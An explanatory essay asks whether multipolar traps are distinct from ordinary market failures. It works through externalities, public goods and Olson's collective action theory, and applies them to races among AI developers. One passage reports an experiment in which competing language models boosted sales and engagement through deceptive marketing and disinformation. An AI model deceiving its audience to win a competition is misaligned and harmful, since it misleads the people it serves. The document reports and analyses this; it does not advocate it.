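# Are Multipolar Traps More Than Ordinary Market Failures?

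## What a multipolar trap is, and the claim that it is nothing new

In a multipolar trap, competition pushes each party to sacrifice something they all value, and none can stop alone without losing out. Two countries that would both rather build hospitals than missiles may each keep building missiles because the other does. Writers on artificial intelligence apply the term to the field's most advanced companies, whose leaders might like to spend longer on safety work but expect to fall behind if they do.

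Economists have studied situations much like this for about a century, under names such as externality, public good and collective action problem, so it is fair to ask whether the newer term adds anything. If a race among AI developers is a familiar sort of market failure, familiar remedies such as a tax or an enforceable agreement ought to work on it. Otherwise, governments might apply those remedies and fail to stop the race.

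### Alexander's essay

Scott Alexander's blog post *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) gave the idea its best-known form. Moloch is an ancient god of child sacrifice who appears in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, and Alexander uses the name for whatever keeps a system going when everyone inside it hates it.

A multipolar trap starts with a competition for some X, such as profit, territory or votes. Someone discovers that giving up another value gets them a little more X. Those who make the trade prosper, and those who refuse lose ground or disappear, so before long everyone has made it. Their relative positions are then roughly the same as before, but all of them have lost the value. Then someone finds another value to trade, and the process continues, Alexander writes, "until all other values that can be traded off have been".

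Alexander draws this pattern from fourteen varied examples. Countries spend between 5 and 30 percent of their budgets on defense, mostly on weapons that sit unused. Governments cut taxes and regulations to attract businesses from one another. A garment maker who would like to pay better wages cannot, because cheaper rivals would take the customers. The purest case is an imaginary island of rats that at first have spare food and make art. Once the population reaches the ten thousand that the island can feed, a sect that gives up art to spend more time foraging loses slightly fewer members in each generation than the rest do, until eventually no rat makes art. In the last four examples, which include science and the US Congress, competition is too weak to reduce everyone to subsistence, but it produces waste that nobody inside the system has a reason to end. For example, a journal that alone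 began to publish negative results would look duller than its rivals.

Before the fourteen cases, Alexander gives another that does not fit the definition at all. He imagines a country where every citizen must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and where everyone must unite to kill anyone who disobeys this rule or fails to enforce it. Everyone complies despite hating the arrangement, but nobody is competing for anything. They comply because the others would punish them if they didn't, not because a rival would gain an advantage.

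The prediction that competition will destroy every value that can be traded for an advantage is conditional. Alexander names four things that hold the process back: spare resources, physical limits, the fact that firms and politicians often win by giving people what they want, and coordination. He expects technology to weaken the first three faster than it improves coordination. Critics reply that competition is rarely strong enough to destroy every value anyway. Alexander describes ordinary coordination as agreements plus some means of enforcing them. A government can supply both, as it could for the fish farmers in his essay who pollute a shared lake. But governments also compete with one another, so he hopes for a single superintelligent AI that shares human values and stands above all competition.

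### Equilibrium and efficiency

Alexander tells this story largely without technical vocabulary. The economist's version needs two concepts, and a small example shows both. Suppose each of two countries can either arm or build hospitals worth 2 to it. If neither arms, each gets 2. If only one arms, it gains 3 from its military advantage, while the other keeps its hospitals but loses 3, so the payoffs are 3 and −1. If both arm, the advantages cancel and each gets 0.

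A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own choice. Here the only equilibrium is for both countries to arm. A country that disarmed alone would fall from 0 to −1, and if both had disarmed, either could rise from 2 to 3 by arming. John Nash defined the concept in 1950, and *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the default solution concept of game theory. The paper also proves that no rule for adjusting behavior over time that meets a few minimal conditions leads players to a Nash equilibrium in every game. So the existence of a bad equilibrium does not by itself show that a group will reach it, and much of Alexander's essay is about how groups get there.

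An outcome is Pareto efficient if no feasible change would make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. Mutual armament is inefficient, since both countries prefer mutual disarmament. But the outcome in which one country is armed and the other defenseless is efficient, because any change would make the armed country worse off. Hammond (1997) makes the same point in *The Efficiency Theorems and Market Failure* with a dictator who consumes everything except what keeps a group of slaves alive, an arrangement that can be efficient. Hammond therefore treats efficiency as necessary for an acceptable outcome but far from sufficient. A competition that ends with one party crushing the rest may likewise involve no inefficiency, and so may not count as a multipolar trap, however bad it is.

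Economists connect the two concepts through the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics, which gives conditions under which self-interested trade leads to an efficient result. John Ledyard's *Market Failure* reduces them to three. There must be enough markets, meaning everything people care about has a price. All consumers and producers must behave competitively, so that nobody can move prices to their own advantage. And there must be an equilibrium, in which supply matches demand at the going prices.

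The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some other allocation would be better than the market equilibrium for at least one person and worse for nobody. Anyone better off under it must be getting goods they could not afford at the going prices, or they would have bought them already. Everyone else must be getting goods worth at least as much as what they now have, since otherwise they could have bought those goods and spent the change on something they liked better. The new allocation therefore costs more in total than the old one. But firms are already making as much profit as they can at those prices, so they cannot produce a more valuable total, and the supposedly better allocation is impossible. This reasoning works only if people's purchases capture everything that matters to them. It fails when, for example, they are affected by a neighbor's smoke, which nobody buys or sells.

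Hammond calls the theorem's assumptions extraordinarily weak, while Marginal Revolution's *The First Fundamental Theorem of Welfare Economics* (2007) calls them reasonably strong, listing very large numbers of buyers and sellers, perfect rationality and perfect information. They disagree less than this suggests, because Hammond takes complete competitive markets as the starting point and remarks on how little else one needs to assume about people's preferences, while the blog post is about how seldom real markets come close to that starting point.

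A market failure occurs when a market settles on an inefficient outcome. Marginal Revolution warns against inferring that a market must be inefficient because one of the theorem's conditions is missing. The conditions are sufficient for efficiency, but nobody has shown that they are necessary. Similarly, fierce competition in an imperfect market is not enough to show that the competitors are in a trap. Showing that requires describing a feasible alternative that all of them would prefer.

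### Trivial, or merely familiar

The wiki entry *Moloch* on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research site, uses these concepts to restate Alexander's idea in one line, calling the situation "a bad Nash equilibrium". Its example is scientists who spend more and more time on grant applications because their peers do, and end up with no more money than before and less time for science. If they all promised to spend less time on applications, each would have a reason to break the promise.

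In October 2024, a user called Arepo posted *What wheels do EAs and rationalists reinvent?* on the forum of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. Arepo asked for a list of the community's concepts and their academic equivalents, and suggested that Moloch was the tragedy of the commons. Mo Putera thought "coordination failure due to positional arms race" was a closer match. Linch wrote that the core idea, that Nash equilibria may not be Pareto efficient, is close to trivial, but defended the new presentation as a different angle on the same problem and perhaps a better way to teach it. Karthik Tadepalli agreed that the idea was close to trivial and asked what specific element went beyond it, but nobody in the thread answered.

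Linch and Tadepalli were describing slightly different things. Tadepalli's trivial idea was that a game can have several equilibria, some better than others, so players may get stuck in a poor one. The experiment in *Effect of disclosing the relation between effort and unit reliability* used a game with more than one equilibrium. Two workers each decide how many tokens to spend on the reliability of their own part of a system, which works only if both parts do. Both spending nothing is an equilibrium, and so is both spending six. The two armed countries, by contrast, have no second equilibrium to move to. Linch's formulation covers both games, while Tadepalli's covers only the workers'. A group trying to get out of a bad outcome needs different things in each game.

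The idea is surely trivial as mathematics, but a trivial truth can still be a useful way of sorting cases. Arepo also offers a fairer test in *What wheels do EAs and rationalists reinvent?*: the charge that Alexander added nothing would be false if the concept usefully unified previously separate fields. Alexander's essay does bring arms races, tumors and tax competition under one description, but biologists had been applying game theory to animals since the 1970s, so some of that unifying was already done.

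Loose usage makes the question harder to settle. The linguistics blog Language Log, in *"Moloch's bargain"?*, reproduces the abstract of an experiment in which language models competed for simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3 percent increase in sales came with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, and a 7.5 percent gain in engagement came with 188.6 percent more disinformation. The researchers named the pattern after Moloch. These figures show harm to the audiences, but they don't show that the competitors themselves end up worse off. An economist could easily classify that result as harm to others or as a problem of misinformed buyers.

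### The reduction thesis

The reduction thesis is the claim that multipolar traps are market failures that economists have already described, and that they need no diagnosis or remedy of their own. Many of Alexander's examples involve no market, so "market failure" here has to mean any inefficient equilibrium.

1. Every multipolar trap is an inefficient equilibrium.
2. Every inefficient equilibrium comes from effects on others that the chooser does not bear.
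3. The known remedies for such effects work on these cases too.

Therefore the concept of a multipolar trap adds neither a diagnosis nor a remedy.

Premise (1) looks true almost by definition. If no participant can stop alone without losing out, the situation is an equilibrium, and if all have given up something they value for no lasting advantage, it is inefficient. The rats fit this description less easily, because no rat weighs art against food and picks food; the artists just leave fewer descendants. We can still call the end state an equilibrium, but its payoffs are numbers of offspring, and the rats who have lost their art may not miss it.

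One can prove premise (2), provided that "effects on others" has a wide enough meaning. Let *s* be the equilibrium choices and *t* some alternative set of choices that is better for at least one player, *i*, and worse for nobody. Because *s* is an equilibrium, player *i* could not have gained by switching alone. Writing *u*ᵢ for that player's payoff and the subscript −*i* for everyone else's choices,

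*u*ᵢ(*t*ᵢ, *t*₋ᵢ) > *u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*t*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ).

Player *i* makes the same choice at both ends, so the difference must come from what the others do. The proof is sound, but it relies on a very broad sense of "effect". A baker who loses customers to a better baker also suffers an "effect" in this sense, and economists do not ordinarily think it needs correcting. Nor do they usually class every inefficiency as an externality. The coffee growers in Alexander's essay use a pesticide that makes their customers ill without the customers' knowledge, which would probably appear in a textbook as a case of unequal information.

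The argument therefore depends mostly on premise (3), which no definition can make true. There is good reason to believe it in principle, because the first welfare theorem fails when some effects have no price, and Hammond shows how a complete set of prices for those effects would let it apply again. But this doesn't show that anyone can set and collect those prices, and rival states may have no body that can.

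Much also depends on what "reduces to" means. It can mean that two situations have the same formal structure, so that one payoff table describes both, that people end up in them for the same reasons, or that the same remedy works on both. Two situations may match in one of these senses but not another. The rats and the armed countries could share a payoff table, but differential survival explains what happens to the rats, while the calculations of governments explain what happens to the countries. Two factories that pollute each other's water and two states that arm against each other may match in structure and in explanation, but only the factories have a government above them that can fine them both. The country of electric shocks differs in structure from an arms race, but a simultaneous and credible agreement to stop would help with either.

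The commenters who called the idea trivial were talking about its structure, and they were largely right about that. But the argument's conclusion is about diagnosis and remedy, and a shared payoff table isn't enough to establish either.

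## Externalities: costs that fall on others

Economists explain many bad equilibria by pointing to an externality: an effect of one party's choice on another's welfare for which the first party neither pays nor receives payment. A factory's smoke dirties the sheets at the laundry next door, and the factory's owner contributes nothing to the extra washing. When deciding how long to run the machines, the owner looks at the private marginal cost of another hour, meaning the fuel, wages and materials it uses up. The social marginal cost also includes the harm to everyone else:

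social marginal cost = private marginal cost + marginal harm to others.

If that harm is greater than zero, the owner runs the machines longer than someone who bore all the costs would. If premise (2) of the reduction thesis is right, every multipolar trap contains a gap like this.

### From smoke to missing markets

The British economist A. C. Pigou put the gap between private and social costs at the center of *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), though he wrote of "net product" where later economists usually write of costs. In his standard case, one person does something for another in return for payment and incidentally helps or harms third parties. Nobody can make the third parties pay for the help, or get them compensation for the harm. His examples included smoke, lighthouses and scientific research. He wanted governments to close the largest gaps, mainly with taxes and subsidies.

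Economists then neglected the subject for more than thirty years, as Medema (2020) shows in *"Exceptional and Unimportant"?*, a history of the idea. The few who mentioned it worked out where the gap comes from. Pigou had imagined two roads between the same places, one good but narrow and the other bad but broad. Drivers overuse the good road and underuse the bad one, so he proposed a tax on the good road. Frank Knight answered in 1924 that a private owner of the good road would charge a toll and get the same result, so the problem was that nobody owned the road. Richard Kahn applied similar reasoning to air in 1935, arguing that factories emit too much smoke because nobody charges them for the air they use. The word "externality" entered the economics literature only in 1957, in an article by Francis Bator.

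Arrow (1969), in *The Organization of Economic Activity*, gave these remarks a general form by treating each external effect as a commodity that has no market. Suppose that one person's handsome house pleases the neighbors. Arrow would count the house as its owner enjoys it, the house as the first neighbor enjoys it, and so on, as separate goods with separate prices. Let *q* be the cost of making the house a little handsomer, and let *p*ⱼ be what person *j* would pay for the improvement, with a minus sign if *j* dislikes it. Efficiency requires the owner to keep improving the house until

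*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ = *q*.

At that point the last improvement is worth exactly what it costs, counting its value to everyone. If each neighbor paid *p*ⱼ, the owner would have a reason to go that far, and the first welfare theorem would apply again. In practice the neighbors pay nothing, so the owner stops when further improvements are no longer worth their cost to the owner alone. Arrow therefore also describes an externality as the difference between the price the beneficiary would pay and the zero price the provider receives. According to Berta (2016), this work is the source of the definition of externalities used in general equilibrium theory, the study of all of an economy's markets together.

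Arrow gives two reasons why these markets rarely exist. A seller must be able to withhold the good from people who don't pay, but nobody can supply clean air to only one household on a street. Each of the extra commodities also has only one buyer and one seller, so no competition pushes its price toward an efficient level. But Arrow doesn't regard every missing market as an externality. People cannot insure against many risks or contract today for most goods they will want in the future, and he thinks it unhelpful to describe these gaps as effects that one person has on another.

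### The fish farmers' lake

Alexander's polluted lake shows the gap between private and social cost in dollars. The full example is in Slate Star Codex's *[REPOST] The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017), a reprint of a critique of libertarianism he wrote about five years earlier. A thousand identical fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month if the water were clean. Each farm's waste lowers the profit of every farm, including its own, by $1 a month. A filter costs $300 a month and removes all of a farm's waste.

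If *k* farms run without filters, each of them earns 1,000 − *k* dollars, and each farm with a filter earns 700 − *k*.

| Farms without filters | Profit with a filter | Profit without one | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | – | $700,000 |
| 1 | $699 | $999 | $699,300 |
| 400 | $300 | $600 | $420,000 |
| 1,000 | – | $0 | $0 |

A farmer who switches off a filter saves $300 and loses $1 to the extra waste, for a gain of $299 no matter how many others have already done the same. But each filter switched off reduces the total profit of the thousand farms by $700. The first few farmers to switch off their filters do very well, but once more than 300 have done so, even those without filters earn less than the $700 that everyone earned at the start.

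Three economic terms describe this situation. The waste is an externality, because running without a filter costs the farmer $1 and the other 999 farmers a total of $999. The filter costs $300, which is more than the private cost of $1 but less than the social cost of $1,000, so each farmer goes without one even though it would be worth buying for the group. The clean water is a public good, because one farm's benefit leaves no less for the others and no farm can be excluded. The decision about the filter is a prisoner's dilemma with a thousand players, because each farmer does best by switching off whatever the others do, but all of them prefer the outcome in which nobody switches off to the one in which everybody does.

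Alexander treats the lake as a coordination problem, in a different chapter from externalities, which he defines as accidental effects on people outside a trade. His example of an externality is an amateur wasp farmer whose insects sting the whole neighborhood. A rule against keeping wasps would help the neighbors but leave the wasp farmer worse off, while a rule requiring filters would raise every fish farmer's profit from nothing to $700. An externality can trap the people who cause it only if they also suffer from it, so most textbook examples of pollution are not multipolar traps.

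The fish farmers' incentive to pollute the lake doesn't depend on competition. If the thousand farms sold different fish in different countries, each would still gain $299 by switching off its filter. In Alexander's story, the others switch off their filters because they see one farmer, Steve, making more money, but they would have had the same reason if they had never heard of him. The garment makers in the Moloch essay, however, are competing for customers.

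Two obvious remedies fail in Alexander's example. A voluntary pact to use filters gives each farmer a reason to stay out and let the others sign. Dividing the lake into private plots doesn't help, because waste drifts across the boundaries. Arrow's approach would need 999,000 separate markets, one for each farm's effect on each other farm. A farm that cleaned its water also could not withhold the benefit from a neighbor who refused to pay a dollar for it. Alexander concludes that someone has to force the farmers to use filters.

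### What premise (2) amounts to

The earlier proof of premise (2) is shorter if it starts from the opposite case, where nobody's choice affects anyone else's payoff. Each player in a Nash equilibrium then already has the highest payoff that any combination of choices could give them, so the equilibrium is efficient. The converse of premise (2) is false, because an outcome can be efficient even when someone harms others. When only Steve has switched off his filter, he earns $999 and the others earn $699 each. If the farmers can't pay one another, this outcome is Pareto efficient, because every alternative leaves Steve with less.

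Arrow saw that the broad sense of "effect" in premise (2) could cover a great deal. If people spend money campaigning for a law against someone else's private conduct, such as taking drugs, an economist who infers preferences strictly from behavior has to say that the conduct affects the campaigners' welfare. Arrow asks, but doesn't settle, whether the concept of an externality must then cover everything anyone cares about, or whether policymakers should, in the spirit of John Stuart Mill, refuse to count some preferences.

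An externality can be defined more narrowly, as an effect that causes market failure. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis take this to be the modern sense of the word, and they argue that many "network externalities", the benefits that users of a product get from other people's using it, don't qualify. This definition is convenient for economists, but it makes premise (2) nearly a tautology, because an effect counts as an externality only if it makes the outcome inefficient. To learn anything from the premise, we need a way to recognize externalities before we know whether the outcome is efficient.

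### Effects that run through prices

Economists usually try to do this by asking whether an effect runs through market prices. Scitovsky (1954), in *Two Concepts of External Economies*, looked for the source of inefficiency in "direct interdependence", where one party's actions affect another's welfare or output outside the market. Economists call such effects, which include smoke and noise, technological externalities. A pecuniary externality, by contrast, runs only through prices. The libertarian reference page *Which is a sign of the market working* treats losses of this kind as evidence that a market is functioning, and gives the example of supermarket self-checkout machines, which reduce demand for cashiers and so lower their wages.

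Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986), in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*, explain why price effects normally cancel. If the price of bread rises by a dollar, the buyer of each loaf pays a dollar more and the seller receives a dollar more, so the gain offsets the loss. People also change how much they buy and sell, but if the price change is small, these adjustments hardly affect their welfare, because they were already making the best choice available and a small move away from it makes little difference.

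Greenwald and Stiglitz then show how special the conditions for this are. Imagine that a government imposes a small tax *t* and makes payments that keep every household exactly as well off as before. If it has money left over, the original equilibrium was inefficient, since the government could share the surplus out and make everyone better off. Starting from no taxes, the surplus *R* changes at the rate

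d*R*/d*t* = Π − *B*,

where Π is the tax's effect on firms' profits, and *B* is its effect on the spending that households need to stay equally well off. Neither term includes the ordinary price effects, which have canceled. Both terms count only effects that come through other things people care about and do not individually control, such as the level of pollution. If the tax changes none of these, the surplus is zero.

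But when people are poorly informed, market transactions determine some of those other things. Greenwald and Stiglitz consider employers who hire from a pool of workers but can't tell the skilled from the unskilled. Each employer's profits depend on the average quality of the pool, which depends on who will accept the going wage. Any small tax that raises average quality would produce a surplus. A wage change that looks purely pecuniary therefore affects efficiency. Lee and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete*, had argued something similar about economies where people can't make contracts covering every risk.

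Greenwald and Stiglitz remark that practically all economies have imperfect information and incomplete markets. Taken at face value, this means we can no longer neatly separate harmless price effects from harmful direct ones. But their result concerns what a well-chosen tax could achieve in principle, not whether any political process would choose it. And to show that a particular firm's lost sales are a social harm, someone still has to identify the distortion that the price change makes worse.

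### Who is in the trap?

A price war shows why this matters for multipolar traps. Suppose two bakers sell identical loaves that cost $2 each to make, and a hundred customers each buy one loaf a day from whichever baker is cheaper, splitting evenly if the prices are equal. Each baker can charge $5 or $4. If both charge $5, each sells fifty loaves and makes a daily profit of $150. If only one cuts the price to $4, that baker sells all hundred loaves and makes $200, while the other makes nothing. If both cut, each makes $100.

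The bakers face a prisoner's dilemma, as in the lake example. Each does best by cutting the price whatever the other does, yet both end up with less. But the $100 a day that they lose between them goes to their customers, who save a dollar each. If cheaper bread also attracts people who would pay $4.50 for a loaf but not $5, those people gain as well, and the bakers earn something on each extra loaf. The equilibrium is inefficient if only the bakers are counted, but not if the customers are included, because going back to $5 would make a hundred people worse off.

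Premise (1) of the reduction thesis, that every multipolar trap is an inefficient equilibrium, is therefore true if "inefficient" means inefficient for the competitors. But economists normally count everyone when they speak of market failure, and by that standard a price war can be a multipolar trap without being a market failure. A defender of the thesis can reply that a price war should count as a trap only if the population as a whole loses. That restriction is reasonable, but Alexander's definition doesn't include it. He compares the competitors' positions before and after the sacrifice and leaves out their customers.

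Escaping this kind of trap may harm everyone else. The bakers could escape by forming a cartel and agreeing to charge $5. Arrow points out that if bargaining cost nothing, customers could respond by threatening not to buy and striking a deal with some of the sellers. Cartels survive because a few producers can negotiate with one another easily, while thousands of customers can't. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a long reply to the Moloch essay, treats cartels and mergers more favorably, as evidence that competitors can cooperate. In one of its examples, makers of cathode-ray tubes, the bulky component of old television sets, formed a cartel to reduce production as demand fell. Nintil argues that a cartel need not be inefficient, since high prices would attract new competitors if they could enter the market. That may be so, but the example shows only that the manufacturers escaped their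 trap. To judge the result, one would also need to know what television makers paid.

The garment maker who would like to pay better wages is harder to classify. Workers would gain if every maker paid more, and the makers might lose little if they all raised prices together. But people who buy cheap clothes would pay more, so the change would not benefit everyone. Nintil raises the more basic doubt that factory owners may not care much about their workers. In that case, the owners are paying the wages they want to pay and sacrificing nothing they value.

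A race between AI developers can create both pecuniary and non-pecuniary externalities. When one company releases a model early and takes customers from another, the rival's lost revenue is a pecuniary externality, and the customers may well be better off. If the company skipped safety tests to release early, it may also have exposed people who never bought anything from either firm to a greater risk of injury in an accident, a risk that no price reflects. An agreement among developers to slow down might make such accidents less likely, or it might mainly raise prices, and the developers could welcome it in either case.

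### Battistoni's objection

Some political theorists think the word "externality" misdescribes harms like these. Alyssa Battistoni develops this view most fully in *In the Shadow of Commodification*, the introduction to her book *Free Gifts*. She finds it bewildering that economists attribute climate change, which politicians routinely call an existential threat, to what sounds like a small technical error in prices. In her view, missing prices are widespread and a normal feature of capitalism, extending from pollution to the ecosystems that keep the planet habitable and the unpaid housework that keeps people alive. She also argues that a polluter's freedom to harm its neighbors comes from class power, which economists obscure when they describe the two sides as parties to a missing trade.

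If Battistoni is right, the reduction thesis is wrong about what kind of problem multipolar traps are. Calling the loss of some value a side effect suggests that competition otherwise works well, but Alexander claims that competition itself drives the loss. The term "side effect" plainly doesn't fit an arms race, because each country builds missiles to threaten the other.

An economist can reply that the definition doesn't imply any of this. An effect is external if it is outside the price, even if it is enormous, predictable or deliberate. Medema shows that Pigou, one of the idea's founders, considered external effects pervasive. James Meade complained in 1945 that a colleague had ignored "a basic, if not the basic, problem of the welfare economist", and in 1952 William Baumol criticized economists for treating externalities as "freakish exceptions".

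Those complaints also show that some economists did what Battistoni criticizes. Scitovsky dismissed most externalities as exceptional or unimportant, partly because he thought regulation usually dealt with smoke and noise, and Bator left them out of his model in 1957 because including them would make its results less definite. Her criticism fits that generation of theorists well, but it doesn't show that the definition is wrong.

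Madison Condon, a law professor, makes a more practical version of the objection in *Is Climate Change an Externality?*. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 directed regulators to protect public health, not to find an efficient amount of pollution. Cutting exhaust fumes then looked expensive enough to bankrupt the car industry. According to Condon, carmakers invented the catalytic converter only because they risked being shut down under the law, and afterward the cost was manageable. In the lake example, if a filter cost $1,200 a month, leaving the water dirty would be efficient, because each farm's waste does only $1,000 of damage. A regulator who relied on that calculation would do nothing, while a ban might lead someone to invent the $300 filter. An economist would answer that a charge on waste also rewards the inventor of a cheaper filter, and that one success for a strict law doesn't show that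 a charge would have failed.

The economist's reply is weaker against Alexander's prediction that competitors will keep finding new values to sacrifice. To calculate an externality, an economist starts with a list of possible actions and works out which impose unpriced costs. In Alexander's account the list keeps growing, because whoever finds a new way to push costs onto others gains an advantage. Economists can classify each new sacrifice as an externality after it happens, but a government can't use that classification to predict which value competitors will sacrifice next.

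## Public goods and Olson's theory of collective action

Clean water in the fish farmers' lake is a public good because even farms that run without a filter benefit from it. Paul Samuelson worked out how much of such a good a group should have, and Mancur Olson studied how much its members will supply voluntarily. Olson's theory applies to unions, lobbies and military alliances as well as firms, so it can cover many of Alexander's non-market examples.

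### Samuelson's condition

An extra loaf of bread feeds one household, so it is worth baking if that household values it at more than it costs. An extra hour of a night guard's time protects every shop on a street, so it can be worth buying even if no single shop would pay for it. Samuelson put this idea into mathematical form in *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954), and traced it to Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers of the previous 75 years. Let MBᵢ be the value to person *i* of one more unit, and MC the cost of supplying that unit. The efficient quantity satisfies

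MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC.

Arrow's condition for the handsome house has the same form. James Buchanan explains in *Pure and Impure Public Goods* that bread is a special case, because other people place no value on your loaf and the sum therefore contains only your own valuation.

Suppose one large shop and two small ones share a street, and a guard costs $35 an hour. The large shop has twice as much to lose as each small one, and each extra hour of guarding is worth less than the one before.

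| Hour | Value to the large shop | Value to each small shop | Total value | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $40 | $20 | $80 | $35 |
| Second | $30 | $15 | $60 | $35 |
| Third | $20 | $10 | $40 | $35 |
| Fourth | $10 | $5 | $20 | $35 |

The shops should hire the guard for three hours, because the third hour is worth more to them together than it costs and the fourth is not. But if each shop decides for itself, the large one pays for one hour, since a second is worth only $30 to it, and the small shops pay for none. The street gets one hour instead of three, and the shops' combined gain is $45 instead of $75.

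### Olson's groups

Many economists and political scientists once took it for granted that people with a common interest would act on it. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that this doesn't follow, even if all the members are rational and agree on both the goal and the way to reach it. Let *V* be the value of the good to the whole group, *F* the fraction of that value that goes to one member, and *C* the cost. That member gains from paying for the good alone if *FV* > *C*, or equivalently if

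*F* > *C*/*V*.

The first hour of guarding the street costs 44 percent of what it is worth to the three shops together. The large shop receives half the benefit, so it gains even if it pays for that hour alone. Olson would call the shops a privileged group because at least one member gains enough to supply some of the good alone. If eight equal shops shared the same total benefit, none would hire the guard alone, because each would receive only an eighth of the benefit, which is less than the cost.

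Whether the eight shops could manage it together depends on whether they notice one another's behavior. In what Olson calls an intermediate group, nobody gains enough to act alone, but the members can tell who is contributing. A member may keep paying because stopping could cause the others to stop too. Olson considers the outcome indeterminate. A latent group has so many members that nobody notices whether any one of them contributes. It will get none of the good without coercion or some other selective incentive, which is a reward or punishment that depends on the individual's contribution.

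Unions, for example, often make membership a condition of employment. American farm organizations have collected dues by deducting them from the rebates that cooperatives pay farmers. Some groups have nothing similar to offer. In a later encyclopedia article, *collective action* (2008), Olson points out that the unemployed have no workplace to picket, and that no major country has an organization that most consumers belong to.

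The large shop pays the whole $35 for the guard and is $5 better off, while each small shop gains $20 without paying. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and used it to explain why large countries pay a disproportionate share of the costs of alliances such as NATO. The large shop could threaten to stop paying, but the threat isn't very credible, because it would lose more protection than anyone else. Olson's solution is to divide the cost of each hour in proportion to how much each shop benefits. If the large shop paid $17.50 an hour and each small one $8.75, all three shops would want three hours.

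Olson expected larger groups to do worse for three reasons that reinforce one another. Each member gets a smaller share of the benefit, a few members are less likely to find it worthwhile to act for the rest, and organizing everyone is harder. He cited a study of a bank where subcommittees that took action averaged 6.5 members and those that didn't averaged 14. This evidence is rather weak, because the bank's secretary said the bank deliberately kept committees small when it wanted action.

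Later work has qualified the claim about size. The economist Hal Varian shows in *System Reliability and Free Riding* that adding members leaves total effort unchanged if everyone is identical and only the sum of their efforts matters. The efficient total rises, so the group falls further short of it without providing any less. If costs differ between people, a larger group is also more likely to include someone with a low cost of contributing. In experiments by Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), groups of 40 and 100 people did at least as well as groups of 4 and 10 when each contribution was worth the same to every member. According to Resilience's *The logic of collective action* (2013), Gunnar Trumbull's book about the power of weak interests challenged Olson on political grounds and led the writer Jonathan Rauch to consider whether history had overtaken the theory.

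Olson comes close to stating the reduction thesis in his encyclopedia article, where he describes the logic of collective action as "really a general statement of the logic of market failure". If he is right, a multipolar trap that leaves the whole group worse off is another case of people withholding an effort that would benefit them all.

### Total, best and weakest effort

Samuelson's condition doesn't specify how individual contributions combine. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) notes that economists had almost always added them up, and that other rules fit many practical cases better. Varian illustrates the rules with a city's defenses. If everyone builds one wall together and its strength determines the city's safety, safety depends on total effort. If each person builds a section and the enemy will attack the lowest, it depends on the weakest effort. If there are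 several walls and only the highest counts, it depends on the best effort.

In Varian's model, person *i* spends effort *x*ᵢ at a cost of *c*ᵢ per unit and receives *v*ᵢ if the defenses hold. They hold with probability *P*(*F*), where *F* is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of everyone's efforts, so the person's expected payoff is

*v*ᵢ*P*(*F*) − *c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ.

When *F* is the sum or the maximum, the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost makes all the effort and everyone else free rides. When *F* is the minimum, nobody gains by doing more than the least careful person, but anyone who does less lowers their own protection too. Every common level of effort from zero up to some limit is an equilibrium. The least motivated person sets that limit, so adding people with different costs tends to make the system less reliable. If everyone is identical, the best of these equilibria is efficient.

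Hirshleifer concluded that the shortfall in supply is smaller than usual under weakest effort and larger under best effort. He thought this explained why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty. Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* strongly supported these predictions. But their subjects moved in turn, which makes it easier to reach a high supply under weakest effort. A person who goes first can contribute a lot knowing that the next has a reason to match it, whereas people who choose simultaneously may all contribute little because they expect little from one another.

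Published research on AI safety is closer to a best-effort good. Once one developer finds a reliable way to detect deception in a model, a second team that discovers the same method adds little. *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) proposes that developers release a small, open version of each frontier model, because a testing tool that works on the small version would immediately be useful for larger models of the same family. The natural remedy for a shortage of such research is to pay whoever can do it best and publish the results. However, *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) points out that some safety techniques also make models more capable, so a government may prefer to keep them secret.

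Preventing a catastrophe that any one developer could cause is closer to a weakest-effort problem. AI Safety Fundamentals, a group that runs courses on the subject, notes that one actor's harmful decision might be enough, even if that actor means well. Paying the most careful developer to be more careful would achieve little, and the remedy is a minimum standard for everyone. Varian finds that requiring full compensation for any harm wouldn't work here, because people who expect to be fully compensated have no reason to take care themselves. Courts would have to set a level of due care and hold liable only those who fall below it.

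The AI case is less hopeful than Hirshleifer's result suggests. In Varian's model, everyone who benefits from the defenses also helps to build them, but most victims of an AI catastrophe would have no part in developing AI. Developers could therefore settle on a level of care that suits them all and still expose everyone else to far too much risk.

The comparison with the lowest wall is also inexact. Suppose five developers each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one will is 9.6 percent, and one developer can lower it to 7.8 percent by eliminating its own risk. Here each developer's care makes a difference, much as it does under total effort. But if one of the five has a 50 percent chance, the other four can lower the overall chance only from 54 to 50 percent by eliminating their own risks. A minimum standard matters most when developers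 differ greatly in how careful they are.

### A handful of frontier developers

Olson's theory is fairly encouraging about safety research. A leading developer with a lot to lose from an accident anywhere in the industry might fund some research even if nobody else did, and smaller companies would use the results for free. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers could likewise form a privileged group and set safety standards that serve their own interests but also benefit other countries. They add that powers acting separately might instead intensify the race.

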